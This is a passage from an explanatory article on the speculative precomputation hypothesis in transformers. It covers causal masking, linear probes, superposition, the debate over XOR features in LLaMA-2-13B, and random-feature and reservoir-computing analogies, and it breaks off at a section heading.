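# Speculative precomputation in transformers: computing features before the question is known

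## Why a transformer processes text before it knows the question

A transformer is a type of neural network that predicts text, and most large language models are transformers. Given the beginning of a text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. To write an answer or an essay, a program repeatedly picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The network processes the early part of a text, and runs its early layers, before anything in the computation determines what the later text and layers will require. Speculative precomputation is the hypothesis that the network therefore computes a broad library of features in advance, and that later computation uses only a few of them. A feature is a property of the input that the network's internal activity represents, such as "this text is in French".

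*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) starts from the puzzle that trained transformers compute abstract features that look redundant for predicting the next word. Speculative precomputation is one possible explanation, but there are others. The distinction matters when examining a model for abilities it does not normally show, because a feature computed in case a later question needs it may be part of such an ability, while a by-product of other computations probably is not.

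### The parts of a transformer

A prompt about an invented person might read: "Marta Lindqvist was born in Bergen in 1931. She trained as a chemist and later restored church organs in Lisbon. In which country was Lindqvist born?" The text never mentions Norway, so the network has to connect Bergen with its country somewhere between the first word and the answer.

The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and from then on keeps one vector per position in the text. A stack of layers updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between positions, and an MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron, a small network of artificial neurons), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall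 of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update as a plain sum:

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x(i, ℓ) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ, while a and m are what the attention and MLP sublayers add. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so what layer 3 writes is still there at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it by writing the opposite. Space in the stream is scarce. An MLP sublayer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that by the middle of a 50-layer network, 100 neurons per dimension could already have written to it.

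Each layer of the network has several attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at that position. It compares the query at position i with the key at each position j, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted values to the stream at position i. At the end of the Lindqvist question, a head might put most of its weight on "Bergen" and copy information from there.

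A language model of this kind processes text before it knows a question that comes later, because a causal mask lets each position read only from itself and earlier positions. The network applies the mask by setting the score to minus infinity wherever j comes later than i, which makes the weight zero. During training, the network predicts the next token at every position at once, and without the mask it could copy the answer.

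### What the question cannot change

Because of the causal mask, the vector at position t depends only on the tokens up to and including t. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) writes this as h(t) = f(x(1), …, x(t)). Computation at later positions can use earlier vectors but cannot change them. In the Lindqvist prompt, every vector from "Marta" to "Lisbon", at every layer, is therefore the same whether the question is about her country of birth, about her profession, or absent. If P is the paragraph, Q the question and h(P) the paragraph's vectors, the conditional mutual information I(h(P); Q | P) is 0, which means that once the paragraph is given, its vectors carry no information about which question comes next.

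The features a transformer computes before the question arrives can still reflect a guess about it. For example, biographies often precede questions about birthplaces, and training can build that regularity into the weights. But the guess is the same whichever question arrives. *Learning What Matters* (2026), a paper on discarding parts of a stored context to save memory, similarly distinguishes how well the text predicts itself, which a signal can measure before the question exists, from what the question will require.

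"Before" here means that the text's vectors don't depend on the question, and only sometimes that the text is processed earlier in time. *Cartridges* (2025) describes two phases of generation. During prefill, the network processes the whole prompt and stores the keys and values of every position in the KV cache. During decode, it produces the answer token by token, reading the cache and adding to it. If a user sends a paragraph followed by a question, the hardware processes both during prefill, but the mask makes the paragraph's vectors the same as if the question had arrived later. A service can therefore process a long document once and reuse the cache for many questions.

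If the question comes before the paragraph, the vectors at "Bergen" can reflect the question, but the question's own vectors are computed without the paragraph. Only positions after both can combine the full question with the full paragraph.

### Two versions of the hypothesis

In the version by layer, early layers compute features without access to information about which ones later layers will use. The idea arose in a forum discussion, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, where a commenter suggested that early layers compute many features up front and later layers pick out the useful ones. This limitation remains after the question arrives. At the question mark in the Lindqvist prompt, layer 2 can read from every token of the text, but it has to write to the residual stream before layer 20 has derived its result.

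In the version by position, the paragraph's vectors cannot depend on a question that comes later. This is true at every layer. Even at layer 40, after 39 layers of processing, the vector at "Bergen" contains no information about the question.

Evidence for one version does not automatically support the other, because either can be true without the other. Suppose an early layer holds hundreds of features at the question mark and later layers at that same position use three of them. That would favour the version by layer, but leave open whether the paragraph's vectors contain features computed in preparation for a question. Suppose instead that the vector at "Bergen" carries the feature "in Norway" and the answer depends on it. That would favour the version by position, but late layers might have computed the feature from a fairly small set of early features.

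Training also reinforces the two kinds of feature differently. It can reinforce an early-layer feature for improving predictions at the feature's own position across many training texts, even if the feature doesn't help in this one. It can reinforce a feature at "Bergen" that helps only with later questions solely through the loss (the error that training reduces) at later positions.

In all the versions, features meant for later positions have to be ready reasonably early. Attention in layer 31 reads the vectors that layer 30 produced. If the network computes "in Norway" at "Bergen" only in layer 30, the answer position cannot read it before layer 31 and may have few layers left to use it.

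### Eager and lazy evaluation

Instead of computing many features in advance, a transformer could wait for the question and compute only what it needs. Programmers call this lazy evaluation, in contrast to eager evaluation, which computes a result as soon as its inputs exist. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to language models that search a list. In the Lindqvist example, an eager network would work out at "Bergen" that the city is in Norway, has a port and lies on the North Sea coast, in case any of these facts is needed later. A lazy network would store little more than the city's identity and work out the country only when the question required it.

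In ordinary software, eager evaluation can waste time on results that nobody requests. A transformer runs all its layers at every position anyway, so leaving "Norway" out would not make the paragraph faster to process. But computing it early uses weights that could have been used for something else and takes up room in the residual stream. The drawback of lazy evaluation is that the answer position must find the city, retrieve its country and produce the word within a fixed number of layers. The more efficient strategy may well differ from one feature to the next, and a real network can mix the two. Even a lazy network needs "Bergen" to carry enough information for a later position to find it, so the strategies differ partly in degree.

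### Features, probes and use

Researchers can look for a feature such as "in Norway" at a given position with a linear probe. They usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space of all the vectors a layer can produce, and that a vector is a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. To test for one feature, they run the network on many texts, record the vectors at a chosen layer and position, label each text for the property, and fit a linear classifier to predict the labels from the vectors. If the classifier succeeds on new texts, the feature is decodable.

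A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls superposition. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions, so some features' directions overlap, and reading one feature picks up a little of another. This interference is tolerable when features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal case in which two independent features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. Reading a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second fails only when both are present. If each feature occurs in one text in a hundred, this method recovers about 99% of the variance of each. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that the network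 represents.

Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, in which a neuron responds to several unrelated features. Overlapping feature directions can make neurons polysemantic, but so can the choice of axes. Shi and colleagues take two perpendicular feature directions, each aligned with one neuron, and rotate them by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the directions still don't overlap and no information is lost. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions.

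Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, warn that a probe can also overstate what a network contains if the probe learns to do the task itself. Even when it doesn't, its success shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. The network uses a feature if changing that feature inside the network changes the output. Researchers test this by deleting the feature, for instance by removing the vector's component along the feature's direction, or by substituting a vector from another text. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels; a good probe result reaches the second, and evidence of use starts at the fifth.

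Whether a feature is used depends on the prompt. The feature "in Norway" is decisive when the question is about Lindqvist's country of birth but unused when it is about church organs. The hypothesis predicts many features that are unused on most prompts but used on some. A feature that is never used on any prompt would fit the hypothesis poorly.

### Rival explanations of an unused feature

Suppose a probe detects the feature "in Norway" at the token "Bergen", where the next word is "in" and the country appears to make no difference to predicting it. This has four possible explanations, and more than one can hold for the same feature.

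A network may compute a feature that seems not to help predict the next word because later positions may need it, and training rewarded computing it ahead of time. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching, and the position version of the hypothesis requires this explanation. They also describe a breadcrumbs account, in which the feature does help the present prediction in some way the researcher missed, and later positions use it because it is already there. Rofin and colleagues add circuit sharing: the same weights run at every position, so weights that learned to compute the country where the next word depends on it will compute it at "Bergen" too. Finally, the feature may be a side effect of other computation, and training may never have rewarded the feature itself. For example, if some neurons respond both to cities and to dates, their activity differs when both occur, and a probe may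 detect the combination.

| Explanation | If a researcher deletes the feature at "Bergen" | If training changes | If the question moves to the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-caching | The next word is unaffected; later answers about the country get worse | Disappears when later losses cannot shape earlier computation | May give way to the one feature the question asks for |
| Breadcrumbs | Prediction of the next word gets worse, and later answers may too | Survives that change | Stays as long as it helps with the next word |
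| Circuit sharing | Little happens here; the same deletion does harm where the feature is useful | Disappears when early and late positions have separate weights | Stays, because the same weights still run |
| Side effect | Nothing happens, apart from damage to overlapping features | Lasts as long as the computation that produces it; may appear even in an untrained network | Changes only if that computation changes |

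The table lists two changes to training. Myopic training, which Wu and colleagues introduced, removes the incentive to pre-cache by stopping the loss at one position from adjusting what earlier positions compute, but positions still share weights. Rofin and colleagues combine it with untied training, which uses one set of weights before a chosen position and another after it. Neither change reveals much about the version by layer, because both still reinforce a feature that helps prediction at its own position on other texts.

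Deletion is easier because it needs no retraining, but its results are harder to interpret. A null result may mean only that the researcher asked the wrong question. If they delete "in Norway" and then ask about Lindqvist's profession, all four explanations predict no effect on the answer. A second copy of the information elsewhere in the network can also hide the effect of the deletion. An apparent effect may instead come from disrupting neighbouring features that share part of the deleted direction.

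The easiest test is to move the question before the paragraph, though this can only support pre-caching, not rule it out. If the paragraph's vectors lose the features that the question does not call for, the network was adjusting its preparation to the question, which neither circuit sharing nor the side-effect account predicts by itself. If the features stay, pre-caching is still possible, because training may have produced weights that compute the full set of features on every text, with no way to switch this off when the question comes first.

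## Exclusive-or features in LLaMA-2-13B

Speculative precomputation grew out of a dispute about one probe. Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind were studying contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a model's representation of truth without labelled examples. It gives the model each question twice, once with the answer "true" and once with "false", and trains a probe to produce opposite outputs for the two versions. When the team appended "banana" to half of the questions and "shed" to the other half, the method sometimes sorted questions by the added word instead of the correct answer. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, could not see how this happened, because both versions of a question end in the same word and a probe for "banana" would give them the same output.

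Shah replied that the probe had learned an exclusive-or, responding when either the text ended in "banana" or the answer was "false", but not both. He guessed that language models often compute such combinations. Marks found this so implausible that he ran experiments to refute it, but in January 2024 he reported that the results supported Shah.

### Why a linear probe can read AND but not XOR

Exclusive-or, or XOR, is true when exactly one of two conditions is true. If two features a and b each take the value 0 or 1, a linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b + c and outputs "true" when the result is positive. The sum a + b − 1.5 is positive only when both features are present, so it computes AND, and a + b − 0.5 computes OR. If a model represents a and b along separate directions, a linear probe can therefore read AND and OR without further computation by the model.

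No choice of weights does the same for XOR, which would need all four of these to hold:

- neither feature present: c < 0
- only a present: w₁ + c > 0
- only b present: w₂ + c > 0
- both present: w₁ + w₂ + c < 0

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, while adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0. The contradiction disappears if the network also represents the product ab in an extra dimension. This product is 1 only when both features are present, so a + b − 2ab equals XOR exactly. A nonlinear step inside the network has to produce ab. A good XOR probe therefore shows that the network has combined the two features, even if only by accident, which a good AND probe does not show.

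The baseline accuracy for an XOR probe is 75% rather than 50%. OR and XOR give different answers only when both features are present, so a probe that computes OR would score 75% on XOR if the data had equal numbers of all four combinations.

Even for AND, a linear probe can read the result without the model computing it only if the model's values for each feature cluster tightly. One reader of Marks's results pointed out that if two features are thresholds on evenly spread numbers, no straight line isolates the cases where both are present. For this reason, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, distinguish two grades of representation. A feature is weakly linearly represented if some hyperplane separates the inputs that have it from those that lack it. It is ε-linearly represented if some linear readout is within ε of the correct 0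 or 1 on every input. An accurate probe establishes only weak linear representation, but the next layer is guaranteed to be able to combine the feature with others only if it is ε-linearly represented.

### The city statements

Marks used about 1,500 short statements about where cities are, along with their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest.

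| Statement | "Alice" | "not" | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: The city of Calgary is in Canada. | no | no | no | no |
| Bob: The city of Shanghai is not in Mexico. | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Alice: The city of Bangkok is in Thailand. | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy. | yes | yes | yes | no |

A third feature was whether the statement is true. Marks ran the statements through LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model from Meta with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers, and recorded the residual stream at layer 14 over the final full stop. Every statement ends in that token, so any information that distinguishes the statements there must come from earlier in the text. He trained linear probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the other 20%. The probes for XORs scored at or very near 100%.

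Some of these XORs are unsurprising, such as the XOR of whether a statement contains "not" and whether it is true. For statements about which country a city is in, this XOR is true exactly when the city is in the named country, which a model must work out before it can judge the statement. For example, "The city of Chicago is not in the United States" contains "not" and is false, so the XOR is true, and Chicago is in the United States. This XOR also fits a finding by Bürger and colleagues that models represent truth across affirmed and negated statements in a subspace of several dimensions, not along a single direction. Vicidomini (2026) takes that finding as a starting point in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*.

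The XOR of "Alice" and "not" has no such meaning, and Marks considered it the important case. Shah was less sure that it was useless, because negation changes how the rest of a sentence should be read, and a model might therefore routinely combine "not" with other features of the text. Marks thought another variant was a better example. He took random text generated by a LLaMA model, appended "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", and probed for the XOR of "true" and "banana". That probe was also nearly perfect, as was one for a version with the names at the end of the statement.

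In a further test, Marks grouped the statements by whether they contained "not" and subtracted each group's average vector from the vectors in that group. This prevents a linear probe from distinguishing the two groups, but a probe could still detect the XOR of "Alice" and "not". The XOR information therefore does not lie along the direction between the two groups' averages.

The XOR was much less prominent than the features it combines. Principal component analysis orders directions by how much a set of vectors varies along them. "Not" appeared on the first component and "Alice" on the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. This difference helps explain why probes trained on one kind of text fail on another far less often than we would expect if XORs were as prominent as basic features.

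These results concern the layer-wise version of the hypothesis. At the full stop, the model has already read both the name and the "not", and no question follows, so the experiment cannot show whether a paragraph's vectors hold features in preparation for a later question. It also measured only whether XORs are decodable, not whether the model uses them, and Marks said he was using "linearly represents" in a looser sense than usual.

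Layer 14 is also about a third of the way through the network, so it remains unclear where the combination arises. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports layer-by-layer probes of small transformers trained on a cellular automaton whose next state is an XOR of neighbouring cells, so the task requires the feature. After the first layer, a probe could partly read the neighbouring cells but was at chance on their XOR, which it read with 98.4% accuracy after the second layer. Probing LLaMA layer by layer for "Alice", "not" and their XOR would show whether the earliest layers combine them, as the hypothesis suggests.

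### The network with shuffled weights

XORs might appear by chance in any large network. Each layer applies a nonlinear function to mixtures of its inputs, and with thousands of dimensions, some direction might happen to separate the XOR. Marks tested this by shuffling the weights within each parameter matrix of LLaMA-2-13B, which destroys what the model learned but keeps the overall statistics of its weights.

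In the shuffled network, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", as expected, because the same token always enters the network as the same vector even when the weights are scrambled. The XOR probe did not beat the 75% baseline, and probes could not detect whether the statements were true. Marks concluded that the XORs in the real model depend on something it learned.

The control weakens the chance explanation, but it covers only one scrambled network and one kind of text. Other untrained networks do represent combinations of features. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) examines transformers that learn to extract a chosen digit of a number written in a chosen base. Probes could read the intermediate quantities of the textbook formula from the trained models, and could read many of them substantially before training. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide one-layer network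 with random weights represents the AND of every pair of its input features, if only a few features are present at once. XOR can then be read out too, because a XOR b equals a + b − 2ab, where ab is the AND of a and b.

Fabien Roger, another researcher in the discussion, ran a small experiment in which he passed vectors whose entries were all 1 or −1 through ten random layers with skip connections, then probed for XORs of individual entries. The probes failed, but they succeeded when he built each input from many copies of a shorter vector, so that every feature appeared many times. This is likely because a random neuron adds up all its inputs before applying its nonlinearity. If two features are a small part of that sum, their joint effect is lost among the effects of the other inputs, and repeating the features makes it larger. This may also explain why Roger's first result differs from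 the theorem of Hänni and colleagues, since every entry in his vectors is active at once. Real transformers carry much of their information redundantly, though Roger doubted whether they carry enough copies for this to explain Marks's result.

### How much the data can support

Marks trained his probes on about 2,400 statements, each represented by a vector with 5,120 dimensions. With so few points in so many dimensions, a hyperplane can fit almost any labelling, even a random one. This follows from Cover's theorem, which *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) uses to explain why a linear rule that fails on XOR in two dimensions becomes so powerful in thousands. Perfect accuracy on the training statements would therefore be no evidence of an XOR feature, so the test is accuracy on the 20% of statements the probe had not seen.

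The 20% figure soon struck readers as odd because some probes on the shuffled network scored well below 50%, when a probe that has learned nothing should score about 50%. Marks traced this to the way he had split the data. The training and test sets were not independent, because an excess of true statements about a topic in one meant a shortage in the other. Suppose ten statements mention India and exactly five are true. If the training set happens to receive all five true ones and three false ones, a probe may learn that statements about India tend to be true. It would then get the remaining two wrong, since both are false.

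This flaw cannot easily explain the near-perfect XOR probes, because it lowers accuracy. Each statement shares its city and prefix with its negation, but the two have opposite values for the XOR of "Alice" and "not". A probe that memorised cities would therefore misclassify any test statement whose negation was in the training set. The flaw is a bigger concern for the control, because it could have lowered the XOR score in the shuffled network and exaggerated that network's difference from the real model.

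Marks then repeated the comparison on 10,000 inputs. Each began with random text, continued with either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely, and ended with "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". He used the larger set mainly to check that the strange scores far below 50% would go away. He was surprised at how poorly a probe could detect whether the second-last token was "true". When that happens, we can conclude little from a failed XOR probe, because the network may not have carried one of the two features to the probed position. Marks thought a better test would use features that depend on more than one token and that a probe can clearly detect.

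Another participant had run something close to such a test on 100,000 Amazon reviews, using an unnamed internal model. The two features were whether the review was prefixed with "Alice" or "Bob" and whether it was positive. Probes read each feature with more than 90% accuracy, but their XOR with at most 75%, depending on the layer. The participant had low confidence in this early result and described it as trouble replicating Marks's finding. A probe for OR would also reach 75%, so the result is consistent with the model not representing the XOR at all.

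A test on Pythia-70m, which has only 70 million parameters, was similarly discouraging. XOR probes exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer, at training step 16,000. If early layers compute combinations for later layers to select from, the XORs would be expected to appear earlier in the network, though such a small model may have no capacity to spare for them. Together, these results are much stronger evidence for XORs of simple, token-level features in LLaMA-2-13B than for XORs of arbitrary features in language models generally.

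### Computing combinations in case they are needed

Marks had suggested that the MLPs in layers 0 to 5 might compute XORs indiscriminately, while later layers compute a new feature only when there is a reason to. He called this idea wacky, but Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, found it less wacky. Gwern's reply is the first statement of the speculative precomputation hypothesis.

Gwern compared the early layers of a transformer to reservoir computing, in which a fixed random network turns an input into many complicated nonlinear combinations and training adjusts only a simple readout that picks out the useful ones. He argued that the early layers also compute many combinations up front, because a transformer has no recurrent state (a running summary passed from one step to the next) that could carry information about the task to them. In his account, attention in later layers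 then selects the combinations that suit the prompt, a process he likened to gradient descent, and the remaining layers carry out whatever procedure the prompt seems to call for.

He added that early activations are still very local, since little of the forward pass has happened yet. Another participant objected that attention heads can read from all earlier positions even in the first layer, so an early layer may already contain a good deal of information about the text. The objection is sound, but the main argument still holds because early layers run before later ones have computed what information is needed.

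Gwern also connected the idea with pruning, the practice of deleting parts of a trained network, often with little loss of performance. If most of a network exists to try out functions that might be useful, much of it can be removed once training has found the useful ones. A speculative feature might help the finished model with an unusual prompt, or it might help only during training, as raw material from which the network can build something better. In the second case, the finished model could leave the feature unused on every prompt it processes.

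The reservoir comparison is loose because a reservoir's weights stay fixed, whereas training shapes every layer of a transformer and could remove combinations that never help. The mechanism with layers 0 to 5 also covers only some of the evidence. It could explain the XOR of "Alice" and "not", which are both visible in the tokens, but it would not explain an XOR of "Alice" and truth. The model has to retrieve a city's location before it can represent whether the statement is true, and that takes more layers.

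### Interference between ordinary features

Hoagy, another commenter, proposed that the model computes a and b slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, and never computes their XOR as a separate feature. Suppose several attention heads carry information about both features to the full stop. A head's attention weights sum to one, so a head that puts weight on b has less left for a. Neurons that respond to both features can have a similar effect.

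This can be written as a formula. Let v_a and v_b be the vectors that the two features add to the residual stream, and let d be the small change that occurs when both are present:

h = a·v_a + b·v_b + ab·d

The last term contains the product ab, which a probe needs in addition to a and b to compute the XOR. If d is linearly independent of the other two vectors, a probe can read the XOR however short d is, as long as there is little noise along d. If d is one twentieth as long as the other two vectors, the probe has to scale it up by a factor of 40 to obtain −2ab, which also multiplies the noise along d by 40.

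This account predicts faint XOR directions, and Marks found the XOR on the later principal components. It may also explain why the results varied with the text. The city statements are short and nearly identical in form, so little else varies at the final full stop and even a small systematic difference stands out. Amazon reviews vary in many ways, and that noise could easily mask d. The "banana" experiment is harder to explain this way, because the XOR was still readable even though the inputs began with random text. However, the two relevant words were the last two tokens, where Marks placed the probe.

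Hoagy suggested building a small network by hand that computes a set of features in superposition but devotes no capacity to XORs, then probing it for XORs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports a similar experiment on a toy network trained on ANDs. XORs can be read from that network, but they need larger readout weights than the plain features do.

Marks put the most weight on a related explanation. A model has good reason to represent some combinations of features, such as the first name "Michael" with the surname "Jordan", which together identify a particular person. Once the model has computed that AND, a probe can subtract it to obtain the XOR of the two names. "Alice" and "not" don't identify anything in particular, but the model may compute many useful features that each correlate slightly with their combination, and a probe could add up these weak signals. This explanation relies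 on learned computation, so the shuffled network is not evidence against it. Marks was still uneasy about it, because near-perfect accuracy would require either a great many such features or a few with very little noise.

### Utility, accident and the number of XORs

Shah sorted the proposals into two classes. In utility explanations, training rewards XORs because later computation can use them. With directions for a, b and their XOR, a linear readout can compute any Boolean function of the two features. In incidental explanations, which include Hoagy's interference and Roger's redundancy, XORs are by-products of how networks compute and train. Shah expected both classes to be partly true, with some XORs rewarded in their own right and the rest accidental.

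Something has to limit the number of XORs a model computes. If it computed the XOR of any two features it represents, it would also combine those XORs with each other. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, but the number of XORs of two or more of them is close to 2 to the power of 1,000, far more than any network can represent.

Shah thought both classes of explanation stop this naturally. He proposed that incidental XORs get weaker as they involve more basic features, because an XOR of two features is already faint and combining it with a third would make it fainter. If the model computes XORs because they are useful, an XOR of three features is less likely to help with prediction than an XOR of two, so training would put fewer resources into it. Usefulness also explains why basic features are more prominent than XORs, since training gives the most useful features the largest weights.

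Marks did not think the utility explanation worked so easily. The XOR of "true" and "banana" is already useless, so usefulness cannot explain why the model computes it but not XORs of three features. Training must instead have rewarded a general tendency to compute XORs, because some of them turn out to be needed. The model then seems to need a way to apply that tendency to basic features but not to the XORs it produces. Shah answered that the model need not explicitly mark the difference. It might routinely combine other features with "not", use only some of the results, and never produce an XOR of three features.

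The general tendency that Marks described is speculative precomputation by layer. Unlike the other utility explanations, it doesn't require any particular XOR to be useful on the texts where it appears. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* shows that a layer can compute the XORs of all pairs of features with surprisingly few neurons, as long as few features are present at once. This makes the hypothesis feasible, but the interference account fits the faintness of the XORs at least as well without assuming such a tendency.

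### Gwern's predictions

Gwern drew several predictions from his account:

- XORs should disappear as a model approaches perfect prediction, except where they have a clear use.
- Training that favours sparse networks should remove them, and so should distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another.
- Recurrent models, and others that compress what they have read, should compute fewer of them.
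- Deleting them should make a model worse at transfer learning, which means adapting to a new task through further training, and at in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt.

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have tested any of these on XOR features. Some would distinguish between the explanations better than others. Hoagy's account, like Gwern's, predicts fewer XORs under sparse training, which should reduce interference between features. Distillation into a smaller model would be more revealing. Gwern expects it to reduce XORs, but the smaller model has to pack its features more tightly, which should increase interference and produce more accidental XORs. Recurrent models could also help distinguish between the explanations, because a running summary of the task removes Gwern's reason for computing XORs in advance but doesn't stop features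 from interfering.

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a feature is to delete it, but the closest published example concerns a different kind of feature. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines networks with two layers and one attention head per layer, trained on sequences of nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply nested a position was, but deleting the directions the probes used had almost no effect on the task. The networks relied on the identity of the most recently opened bracket, and blocking the one attention link that delivered it made performance collapse. Because these networks only ever performed one task, we can't tell from them whether an unused feature would have helped with another.

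A fair test for XORs would have to include prompts that require them, such as a list of examples labelled "yes" when exactly one of two properties holds. It would support Gwern's view if deleting the XOR direction made the model worse at learning that rule without harming its ordinary predictions. The test would also need to delete other directions of similar variance for comparison, to rule out damage to overlapping features as the cause.

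Models that reason in writing provide some indirect evidence against computing everything in advance. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) follows several models as they solve Boolean problems arranged in a tree, in which the answer at each node depends on the two below it. It measures how cleanly a model's vectors separate into true and false for each node. Separation for a node rises when the model writes out the answers that the node depends on, and falls again once the model has solved the node. Only about three answers are well separated at a time. This looks more like computing results on demand than computing many in advance. However, the measure can differ from the results of trained linear probes, which Marks used to find his XORs and which can recover information that is no longer cleanly organised. The changes in separation also track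 the text that the model writes from one position to the next, so they do not show how many combinations its early layers compute at each position.

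## Random features and circuits that compute many combinations at once

A network that computes features before the task is known needs features that are useful for many possible tasks. One solution is to compute random features and choose how to combine them afterwards. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht showed in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007) that this works for a broad class of problems. More recent theory describes single layers that make every pairwise combination of their inputs available with far fewer neurons than there are combinations. It also sets limits on how many combinations can be made available this way.

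### Random features

Rahimi and Recht wanted to speed up kernel methods. A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), for example, is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A kernel method predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training examples, so it becomes slow when there are millions of examples.

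Their alternative turns each input into a list of D random features:

z_i(x) = √(2/D) · cos(ω_i · x + b_i), for i = 1, …, D

A program draws each b_i uniformly between 0 and 2π, and each ω_i from a distribution that depends on the kernel (for the Gaussian kernel, a standard normal distribution). It does this once, without looking at any labels. The dot product z(x) · z(y) then approximates k(x, y). To see why, take one random feature and multiply its cosines for the two inputs:

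2 cos(ω · x + b) cos(ω · y + b) = cos(ω · (x − y)) + cos(ω · (x + y) + 2b)

The last term averages to zero over all values of b, and the term before it averages to exactly exp(−‖x − y‖²/2) over all values of ω. The dot product is the mean of D such terms, so its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√D. For the Gaussian kernel, the standard deviation of the error is at most 0.1 with 100 features and at most 0.01 with 10,000.

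Only the last step depends on the task. In that step, an ordinary linear regression finds weights β so that β · z(x) predicts the label. A different task on the same inputs needs new weights but can reuse the features. However, ten times the accuracy requires a hundred times as many features.

A unit can help compute XOR without being designed for it. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If features a and b are each 1 when present and 0 when absent, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes AND, because it is 1 when both are present and 0 in the other three cases. This equals the product ab, so XOR is a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1).

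A unit with arbitrary weights can do the same job. For example, ReLU(0.7a − 0.4b) outputs 0 with neither feature, 0.7 with only a, 0 with only b and 0.3 with both. Without the cut-off at zero, it would be a plain weighted sum and output −0.4 with only b. The cut-off adds the interaction that XOR needs, and −2.5a + b + 5·ReLU(0.7a − 0.4b) equals XOR in all four cases. If the two weights had the same sign, the unit would output either zero or a plain weighted sum in all four cases, so about half of all such random units would work.

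### Reservoirs and mixed selectivity

Reservoir computing, which Gwern compared with early layers, applies the same idea to sequences. A typical reservoir updates its state by r(t) = tanh(W·r(t−1) + U·x(t)), where W and U are fixed random weights. Several tasks can share one reservoir if each task has its own readout.

Carrying the past in a single state uses some of its capacity, though. Shi and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat their inputs after a delay. With a two-dimensional state, the solutions they discuss kept five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two steps, and one with a delay of three or more. A transformer doesn't have this problem in the same form, because its KV cache keeps separate keys and values for every position.

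Neuroscientists have found a similar arrangement in the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning and working memory. Many neurons there have mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to combinations of task variables. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) estimated the dimension of the neurons' joint activity across task conditions. Nonlinear mixing raises this dimension, which lets a linear readout sort the conditions in more ways. According to Shi and colleagues, the recorded neurons reached the maximum dimension after resampling enlarged the population. A simulated population with the same noise, in which each neuron responded to only one variable, did not reach the maximum.

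Mixing can also make individual stimuli harder to recover. Orhan and Ma (2015) found this in a model of neurons that average their responses to two stimuli. In their comparisons, averaging hurt recovery more than halving the strength of the neurons' responses did. They suggest that mixing may suit tasks that require a function of the stimuli better than tasks that require the stimuli themselves.

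### How far the comparison with transformers goes

Some transformers compute a fixed set of features and then fit a readout to them. In *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023), Tianyu Guo and colleagues gave transformers lists of examples in which each label was a linear function of a complicated representation of the input. Only the linear function changed between prompts. In the trained models, the lower layers computed the representation and the upper layers fitted the linear function to the examples. However, the lower layers had learned this particular representation because every prompt required it. They were therefore prepared for a known family of tasks, which is much easier than preparing for an open-ended one.

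Ziqian Zhong and Jacob Andreas tested random inner layers in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024). They trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions, and left all other weights random. The models could still learn modular arithmetic, decimal addition and recall from context, so the random layers must have contained a lot of usable computation. However, training could adjust the input embeddings to suit whatever those layers happened to compute.

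The analogy fails, as the reservoir comparison does, because the features of a trained transformer are not random. An unused feature therefore needs an explanation that an unused random feature doesn't. Hänni and colleagues also note that the classical results on random features assume the input has fewer underlying features than dimensions, while in a transformer the features probably outnumber the dimensions and already overlap when they reach a layer.

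### The universal-AND circuit

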